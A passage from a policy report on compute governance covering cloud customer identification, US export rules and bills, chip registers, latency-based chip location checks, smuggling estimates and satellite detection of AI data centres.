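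Resellers can reasonably object to giving a hyperscaler their clients' names, because the hyperscaler could then approach those clients directly. They could instead give the names to the authority and only the numbers to the hyperscaler, which could then add up usage without learning who the clients are. The hyperscaler or an outside auditor would still have to examine a sample of the reseller's files. Errors also accumulate along the chain, so if each of three companies correctly identifies 90% of the customers below it, and a single mistake loses the user, only about 73% of final users are correctly identified.

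The rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use of U.S. Cloud*. But it would not have covered INF Tech's rental from Indosat in Jakarta, because Indosat bought its own servers and was neither an American cloud provider nor a reseller of one.

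### What became of the American proposals

The 2024 proposal grew out of an order that President Trump issued in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers anonymously. Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, since CNAS still saw no binding duty on providers in June 2026. It is unclear whether BIS has formally withdrawn the proposal. In March 2026, BIS withdrew a different draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

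A draft bill dated 11 January 2026, prepared for Representative Josh Gottheimer (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. They would also have to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency if a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a term taken from tax law. The bill's title refers to training AI models, but the duty has no compute threshold. The government could cut off a customer only for malicious cyber activity, so a Chinese company openly training a large model would be reported but could not be cut off for the training itself.

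The bill that Gottheimer introduced with John Moolenaar on 30 June, H.R. 9546 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026), seems to be weaker. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes it as letting cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily. But Moolenaar says it "will require" them to verify users' identities (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026). Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also describes mandatory checks, apparently based on the January draft. Gottheimer's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific about which law the bill would change. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

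Even a voluntary bill would remove the legal risk that cloud companies take when they report suspicious customers. According to Gottheimer's office, current law generally forbids them from giving customers' content or records to the government, a prohibition that any mandatory scheme would also have to lift. But a voluntary bill would not require providers to check their customers, and a provider that never asks who owns its customers will rarely have a suspicion to report.

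Providers that want to share information about their customers with each other face a separate obstacle in competition law, because they are rivals. Egan and Heim recommend that the American competition authorities publish guidance on such sharing. The same authorities have said that companies may share information about cyberattacks if the arrangement is well designed, which is a helpful precedent. A register that holds customer numbers and total compute, without prices, should raise fewer concerns than one that holds contracts.

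### Conditions that travel with the chips

American customer identification laws would not cover companies like Indosat, but those companies need chips. The supplier or its government can make customer checks a condition of sale and refuse the next order if the buyer doesn't carry them out. The remote access rule uses this method by requiring sellers to keep records of a foreign data centre's customer and ownership checks, as National Law Review explains.

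BIS has also tried approving buyers in advance. Under its Data Center Validated End User programme, which began in 2024, an approved data centre could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme into universal and national versions. According to Mondaq, each had its own access and security conditions. Companies with universal status faced limits on where they could put their computing power, and those with national status faced a cap on chips for each country.

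Standing approval suits monitoring well because the operator goes through one thorough examination instead of answering every supplier separately, and it risks losing a valuable approval if it lies. But the November 2026 rule abolished the programme, according to Holland & Knight, so suppliers now have to make their own enquiries about each data centre.

The most detailed customer conditions so far apply to chips going to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced a presumption that it would refuse such exports with case-by-case review. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which lets in Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. An exporter has to meet these conditions, among others:

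- The total processing power of the product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must describe how it checks its customers and keeps out prohibited ones, such as military users.
- The exporter must list the intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or who have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
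- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves.

The list of remote users is the most useful of these for finding coverage gaps, because BIS receives names before the chips leave. But it covers only intended users at one moment, and the published conditions don't require monthly updates or any report of how much compute each user consumed. The laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200 but not who will use it. BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore, where inspection would have been easier, while it considered applications for the same company's data centre in Shenzhen.

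BIS expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. That might be enough time to fill in the form, but it is not enough to vet the customers of a large Chinese cloud provider, so companies have reason to distrust official estimates of how long such checks take.

The conditions on chip sales have barely been tested. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If all of them were H200s, they would increase Chinese companies' computing capacity by about three-quarters from its level at the end of 2025. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals also raise doubts about the vetting, because they included 150,000 chips for Tencent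 and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

### Nvidia's own conditions

A chip company can also set conditions voluntarily. The Financial Times reported on 3 November 2026 that Nvidia wanted cloud companies worldwide to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, Nvidia introduced the condition in the summer, told customers in person rather than in writing, and applied it only to future agreements. UA.News' *Nvidia will not sell chips to clients renting out more than 50%* relays a later CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Nvidia would refuse to sell chips to anyone renting more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Nvidia has not confirmed either report.

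The accounts differ on whether the 50% threshold applies to revenue, services or GPUs. Suppose a cloud provider rents 6,000 GPUs to Chinese companies at $2 an hour each and 4,000 to other customers at $4. Chinese companies would use 60% of its GPUs but bring in 43% of its revenue, so the provider would fail a test based on GPUs but pass one based on revenue.

Any percentage limit also allows more Chinese use as the cloud grows. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese developer, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 70 days. The remote access rule's fixed limit of roughly 757 H100s is far stricter for an operator of that size. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that after BIS announced the rule, companies selling Nvidia's chips told small clouds to exclude Chinese customers completely if they wanted more chips.

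| | Validated End User programme | January 2026 export conditions | Nvidia's reported condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets it | BIS | BIS | Nvidia |
| Who must comply | Approved data centres | Exporters, and buyers in China and Macau | Clouds worldwide, on new contracts |
| What the check covers | Access and security | Customer checks, remote users, physical security | Share of business with Chinese companies |
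| Who receives the information | BIS | BIS, before export | Nvidia, if anyone |
| Position in late 2026 | Abolished | Nvidia has halted H200 shipments | Sellers have reportedly gone further |

Refusing sales may keep chips from prohibited users, but it leaves an authority with nothing to record. Unwritten conditions also can't be audited. A total ban on Chinese customers gives them a stronger reason to rent through a front company, and gives cloud providers a reason not to check closely. For monitoring coverage, a declared Chinese tenant with a monthly usage report is better than one whose cloud provider believes it is Singaporean. Governments that want to deny the compute altogether will weigh this differently.

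Cloud providers that depended on Chinese customers will lose business. One Singapore provider told the Financial Times that customers outside America were hard to find and that strict enforcement would "definitely hurt". But the loss comes from restricting whom providers may serve. A condition that required only identification and reporting would cost them much less.

### When buyers can choose other chips

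Sales conditions bind a data centre operator only while it wants more chips from a supplier that imposes them. Nvidia makes a version of this argument in a statement quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, warning that if the world's clouds rely on foreign-made chips, the models and applications will be foreign too. Nvidia profits from looser controls, but its argument is plausible. A cloud provider that loses its American supplier could fill its next data hall with Huawei chips and serve any customer it liked.

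China is already encouraging the change at home. About a year ago it barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, The Vanguard USA reports. The operators of those sites were unlikely to tell Washington about their customers anyway, so monitoring would lose more if Chinese chips became competitive in places like Indonesia and the Gulf. BIS's 2025 warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips may slow this, but it works by threatening companies that still need American technology.

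If US conditions on chip sales can cover 95% of the chips in a region, and that share falls to 70% over five years, the share they can't cover grows sixfold, from 5% to 30%, even though most of the chips still come from the same supplier. An authority would therefore be unwise to rely on sales conditions for long. These conditions can make operators start identifying their customers now, while host governments write laws that apply to anyone who runs a large data centre, whichever chips it uses. China could also attach conditions to Huawei's exports, but the customer lists would then go to the Chinese government.

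### Sharing between states

Host governments that collect such records will each see only part of a customer's compute. If a Canadian developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP in Norway and 7 × 10^25 in Japan, neither government's records would show the total of 1.1 × 10^26. The governments could cooperate in three ways.

With mutual recognition, Japanese providers would accept a customer check done by a Norwegian provider. This would save money, especially for small cloud providers, but nobody would add up each customer's compute across providers. Developers would also get checked in whichever country had the least demanding checks, so participating countries would need a common minimum standard.

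A joint register would list both entries under one customer number, so officials could immediately see the customer's total compute. It is the best design for coverage but the hardest to get governments to accept, because it would show their companies' plans to foreign officials. Encrypted matching would reduce that exposure.

With automatic exchange, each government regularly sends the others the records that concern them. Norway and Japan, for example, would both report to Canada, and Canada would add up the figures. Each country keeps control of its own database, which makes this easier to reconcile with sovereignty. Automatic exchange also corrects an imbalance in American export licences, under which a Gulf data centre may report to Washington but not to its own regulator.

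### What bank accounts can teach

Tax authorities already exchange bank account information automatically under the Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014. A bank asks each foreign customer where they are resident for tax and checks the answer against its other records. If the customer is a shell company, the bank looks for the people who control it. Each year the bank reports balances and income to its own tax authority, which passes them to the customer's home country. More than 100 jurisdictions take part, including China and most of the well-known tax havens. The United States does not, although it collects similar information on Americans' foreign accounts under its own law.

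Research on bank deposits suggests that such schemes change behaviour and that some of the money moves to places they don't cover. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) studied the treaties that preceded the standard, under which tax authorities had to request information case by case. It found that deposits moved from havens with treaties to havens without them, and that little money returned to its owners' home countries. *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that deposits in offshore centres fell after automatic exchange began, but that the United States seemed to become more attractive as a place to hide money.

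A fall in deposits at participating tax havens therefore overstates a scheme's success. If $100 billion leaves and $40 billion of it reappears in a country that doesn't report, at most $60 billion has become visible to tax authorities, and some of that may have gone into property or gold instead. Similarly, if suspicious compute rentals disappeared from Malaysia after a reporting law, an authority would have to check whether they had moved to Brazil.

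Compute should be harder to move than money in one respect, because a haven can accept another billion dollars overnight but needs a building, a grid connection and a supplier to host another 40,000 chips. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refuse to adopt customer checks. Withholding chips would not remove existing capacity, however. If states with 90% of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 joined a scheme, the remaining states would still have enough for about 42 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

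Annual reporting also suits bank accounts better than training runs, because money in an account is usually still there when the report arrives. Under the bank standard, governments exchange a year's data up to nine months after the year ends, so information about a training run that finished in March could arrive 18 months later. A compute scheme would need reports at least monthly. That should be manageable with a few thousand large customers instead of many millions of bank accounts, but competitors could learn more about a developer's plans from fresher data.

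The comparison with tax reporting fails most seriously over who receives the report. A tax authority wants to know about its residents' hidden money because it can tax it, but a government that learns of a secret training run by one of its own companies may have ordered the run. If Malaysia reported a Chinese-owned customer's compute only to Beijing, nobody else would learn of it, even though the system had worked as designed. Reports on the largest totals therefore have to go to several governments or to a joint body, which brings back the sovereignty objection that automatic exchange was meant to avoid.

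American participation would also matter far more for a compute scheme than it does for the bank standard, which works without the United States, though with a large gap. Synergy Research Group estimates that the United States has 54% of the world's compute capacity, so a compute scheme without it would miss more than half of the total.

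## Closing gaps with physical evidence: chip location and observation of data centres

Customer files, shared registers and sales conditions all depend on somebody declaring a chip or a site. They miss some compute because a smuggler does not report a sale and a government leaves a secret data centre off its lists. To find this compute, an authority needs evidence that the owner cannot easily withhold, such as the location of a chip, the cooling equipment on a roof or the testimony of someone who worked inside.

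### Chips that left recorded channels

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) provides the best current estimate of smuggling. It estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. If the chips were working and well networked, they could complete 17 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each in 90 days. The estimate excludes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

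Epoch AI estimated how many chips have been smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up cases from indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The result depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch AI assumes is about 25% but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10% and under 190,000 at 80%. The 25% figure is an educated guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

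On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each sells a year. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. In the middle of those ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 in total. The median estimate through 2025 was 530,000 H100-equivalents from the export side and 700,000 from the dealer side.

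| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter, as reported by Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from the same source.

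Customs data provide a separate check on the estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price Indosat paid for its racks, the difference would buy about 74,000 Blackwell chips. Countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the discrepancy supports the estimates but doesn't prove them. Tracing individual shipments gives firmer evidence, but about far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million in total.

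The largest prosecution so far began in March 2026, when the US Justice Department charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker. Prosecutors allege that the men arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them to brokers in China's supply chain. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025, though prosecutors seem to believe that at least half of the chips got there. The front company allegedly had nowhere to put most of the servers it ordered.

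Records alone would not have exposed the scheme. To prepare for inspections, the men allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas of the missing servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm while the inspector was there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), written before any court had tested these allegations, concludes that inspectors should check the identity of everyone they meet and make sure the machines work.

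### A register that follows each chip

BIS already holds export filings, but they show how many chips a company has received over the years, not how many it has now. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald point out that in mid-2026 BIS did require such logs, along with twice-yearly reports, from data centres approved under its Validated End User programme.

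Avellar and Grunewald propose a central BIS register of serial numbers and owners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) goes further and would have an inspector check random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. A register that did both would need an entry for each of these events:

| Event | Entry | What could go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacture | Serial number, chip type, first buyer | Nobody knows how many chips to look for |
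| Sale or move | Seller, buyer, new address, date | The register names a company that sold the chips a year ago |
| Spot check | Chip examined, date, result | A smuggled chip stays on the books of an honest-looking owner |
| Retirement | Proof of destruction, or the dead chip itself | An owner reports smuggled chips as broken |

Inspectors could spot-check chips without visiting a data centre. Under one proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who had sent the chips to China would struggle to get them back in time. If 5% of a company's 10,000 chips were missing, 60 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95^60).

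Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden, because data centres replace chips anyway. One American research centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Removing one processor from a rack of 72 closely linked Blackwell chips may be more disruptive, though. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake. Inspectors could also use the replacement rate to check reported retirements. At 0.45% a year, a company with 10,000 chips would retire about 45 annually, so an inspector should ask to see the remains if it reported 1,000 failures in a year.

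Modern AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, so inspectors can detect replicas and swapped stickers by switching on a sample of machines and having each chip sign a random number. Video inspections are cheaper than visits but easier to fake, especially now that software can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by telling staff, without warning, which rack to open.

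A chip register closes the gap in the first of the five links, the record of the chip itself. Where it holds a reliable address, it also points to sites that have not reported. Its coverage depends on cooperation abroad, because a reseller in a third country may not report the next sale.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

An authority can check a chip's position continuously by timing its replies. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the reply took. A machine near the landmark cannot answer for the chip because it doesn't have the key.

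No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Each millisecond therefore allows at most 150 km in a vacuum. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, which reduces the limit to roughly 100 km. The table applies this to a landmark in Johor Bahru, at the southern tip of mainland Malaysia, using approximate straight-line distances.

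| Chip's position | Distance | Fastest reply in vacuum | Fastest reply in fibre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Singapore | 25 km | 0.17 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Southern Hainan, a Chinese island province | 1,950 km | 13 ms | 20 ms |

A chip that answers the landmark in 5 milliseconds is within 750 km of it, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip therefore cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. Response times from Singapore and Johor, however, differ by only a fraction of a millisecond. A 0.1-millisecond delay in a network switch adds as much time as 10 km of fibre, and cables seldom run straight, so the landmark can only show that a chip is somewhere around the strait between the two. This is precise enough for American officials worried about China, but it doesn't tell Malaysian officials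 whether the chip is under Malaysian law.

When the authority suspects cheating, it should calculate the distance limit using the speed of light in a vacuum, not in fibre. If a reply takes 15 milliseconds, the fibre speed puts the chip within 1,500 km, which rules out Hainan. The vacuum speed raises the limit to 2,250 km, so a smuggler with a connection faster than fibre, perhaps partly by radio, could have the chip in Hainan.

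A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls such timing one-sided evidence, because an owner can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer might be in China, or in Johor behind a congested connection. The same paper located a rented B200 to within 79 km where landmarks were dense, and an older V100 to within 298 km where they were sparse. It identified the chips by physical quirks in their hardware rather than by a secret key, which gives a weaker guarantee but works on rented machines that don't offer the customer a signed identity.

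Owners could also attack the system by extracting a chip's key and putting it in a device that stays in Malaysia, or by breaking into a landmark and falsifying its clock. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot reply, so the system cannot monitor it between the factory and the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat timing as an initial warning and would follow up a missing reply or odd result with video, a return request or a visit.

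They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run, which is tiny compared with Nvidia's sales. They think an authority could introduce timing checks within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that it would take two to four years. The shorter estimate has become more plausible since then. Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing location software that times replies to its own servers, reportedly starting with Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's software is opt-in, so an owner with something to hide won't use it. A prototype on a cooperating machine is also little evidence of how well the method would work against a smuggler.

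Location checks keep the first link up to date after a sale, but they don't show who is using a chip or for what. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would have passed every check, because they were in Jakarta, the location listed in the paperwork.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making some form of location verification compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. That year, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* contrasts his claim with reports of traders openly selling H100s in Shenzhen, and describes resistance to the bill in the chip industry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, about a week after the Super Micro charges, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에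 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

By November, the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence act, along with two others on chips and chipmaking equipment (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). In early December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to include all three bills in the final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, as they have every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

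Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. Avellar and Grunewald quote a requirement to equip chips with location verification, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a release from the House committee on China, also says the bill would require location verification. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version doesn't force companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off, and lets existing security practices count. These accounts may be compatible if companies must verify locations but can choose how. A yearly stocktake would then satisfy the law in some cases, though it would be a much weaker check than a timed reply.

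The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to write rules on reporting unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user. If it becomes law in December 2026, those reports may not begin until late 2027. The department could also waive some requirements if they would harm American competitiveness. The law would do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install new software.

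### Finding data centres from outside

Satellites and public documents can reveal a site without any help from its owner. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find leads in company announcements, local news, social media and grid operators' lists of large new customers. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 show where builders have cleared land. The researchers then buy sharper pictures and look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. When they knew only that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

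Permits provide details that the images lack. American data centres usually need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application states how many generators there are and how powerful they are. Drones with thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is running. Records of a company's chip purchases suggest which chips it has just installed.

To estimate the power, the researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans:

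power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

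Omaha was an unusually good match. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's estimates with another figure, such as power calculated from a known number of chips, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, the researchers had adjusted the model using some of the same data, and they expect 80% of estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

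Converting power to compute adds more uncertainty, because the compute per megawatt depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend chips. At the ratio of compute to power for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, the same site would have roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who saw only the cooling equipment could not tell whether smuggled Nvidia chips had replaced some of Huawei's.

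On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its list of data centres covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI states no minimum size for sites on the list, but warns that many below 100 megawatts may be missing. It also describes a standard Amazon design that can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans when seen from above.

### The smallest site that stands out

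Some data centres are large enough to recognise in a picture but too small to find if nobody has mentioned them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the limit for satellites at around 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The training column below uses the same 34% utilisation as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles | Largest run in 90 days |
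| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, conspicuous on a small building | Other data centres; on the electricity meter, smelters and paper mills | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Any of millions of mid-sized commercial buildings | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP |

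The evidence for the limit is thin because it comes from one image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones, but chips are becoming more efficient, so a data centre below the limit can hold more compute each year. With racks like INF Tech's, 10 megawatts would run about 15,000 H100-equivalents, not counting cooling.

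Other facilities can also look like AI data centres in electricity records. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do chemical plants, chip factories, telephone exchanges and cold stores. Cryptocurrency mines are especially hard to distinguish because they are also halls full of hot processors. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, some as large as 500 megawatts. There are also several hundred data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, perhaps more than 1,000, and most were not built for AI.

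Remote observation repairs the second link because it lets the authority locate a site and estimate its capacity without relying on the operator's reports. It seldom reveals which customer uses the site. Epoch AI sometimes cannot identify the user even after a thorough analysis, because developers' rental agreements with cloud companies are often secret.

### Whether a state could hide a large cluster

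Unlike a smuggler, a government can keep permits secret, close the airspace, put the machines inside a steelworks and order the power company to falsify its records. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and divided enforcement into three tasks: keeping declared chips from breaking the rules, keeping new chips out of undeclared sites, and finding already hidden sites. They conclude that finding hidden sites would be the first task to fail as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

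Part of their reasoning comes from sales data. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in that data to a named company. Much of the rest could probably be traced with more work, leaving on the order of a million with no known owner. That is only a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because knowing who bought a chip does not show where it is.

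A hidden data centre also needs construction workers and engineers, any of whom could reveal it. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, took a few thousand construction workers about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). This reward might tempt an employee of a Malaysian reseller more than a Chinese or Russian engineer whose family lives near the site.

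Koopmanschap and Barten estimate which sizes of site are detectable, but not how long detection would take. That depends heavily on the assumed chance of discovery. If outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering a site each month, they would find half of these sites within 14 months and 71% during a two-year construction period. With a 1% chance, finding half would take almost six years. Neither figure can be checked against a published record of hidden AI clusters, because none exists. The monthly chance would also change during a project, since a building site with cranes and lorries is easier to notice than a finished hall.

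Timing matters because a large training run can finish quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 34 days, so an authority that discovers the site a year after it opens may be too late to stop the first model, though it may still be able to stop the next one.

More unusual hiding places seem less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a seabed data centre would be uneconomic for anyone not mainly trying to hide it, and that the best time to detect it would be while contractors were making its pressure vessels and laying its power cable.

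The chip register is therefore more valuable than a better satellite. If every new chip goes to a known site, inspectors have to search only for the chips that were missing when the register began, and those gradually become obsolete. But inspectors should also look beyond what the register lists. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret weapons programme. Avellar and Grunewald cite this failure to argue for combining inspections with other evidence about a country.

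### Security, privacy and foreign control

A foreign buyer may reasonably worry that software connecting a chip to an American company's servers could contain a flaw that lets hackers in, or a hidden command that switches the chip off. However, a location check needs very little access, because the chip just has to sign a number and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald would give this function only a limited connection to the rest of the processor. A buyer who cannot read the software still has to trust Nvidia that its access is limited. An independent review of the code would help, and so would a legal ban on adding remote shut-off to the same update.

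Privacy is easier to protect. Measuring signal delay usually locates a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which reveals little about a company that has already published its address. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that measures the delay itself and proves it is in a permitted area without revealing where. Such a chip would need stronger physical protection than today's chips have. The register is a bigger risk, because a thief who copied it would have the addresses of the world's large clusters. It should hold no customer names, and inspectors should see only the entries they are checking.

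Rival governments have the hardest time trusting each other's evidence. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises a plan to declare about 99% of global AI compute because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. Even the undeclared 1% would have been about 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, makes the related objection that each extra assurance may expose something of strategic value, while limiting the exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit.

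Researchers have proposed that both sides of an agreement build or examine the verification equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests mutually approved devices that record a random sample of the traffic inside a cluster. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would add a jointly verified data centre where each side could check the other's claims without seeing the underlying data, and considers this possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Such devices could show what a declared cluster was computing as well as where its chips were, but they work only at sites whose owners admit inspectors. Satellites need no permission, though they can detect only the larger sites.

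## Testing whether coverage has improved

The number of reports is the easiest figure for a government to publish, but it can rise without coverage improving. Suppose a country's cloud providers filed 1,200 reports on large customers last year and 3,000 this year. If the number of AI chips in the country also grew 2.5-fold, reporting only kept pace, and the amount of unreported compute grew 2.5-fold too. Providers can also raise the count by splitting one customer into several entries, or by reporting harmless customers to be safe.

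Counting laws is also a poor way to test whether coverage has improved, judging by the rules against anonymous companies. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the laws of 61 jurisdictions with two experiments, ten years apart, in which researchers asked firms to set up a company for a secretive customer. By 2015, even the jurisdictions with the weakest laws had stricter ones than most of the leaders had in 1990. But a decade of new rules made no visible difference to the experiments' results. In the first (2010–11), 8.7% of requests led to an offer with no identity check, and in the second (2020–21), 10% did. The two samples of firms differed, so this doesn't prove that compliance got worse, and the experiments began too late to measure any improvement before 2010.

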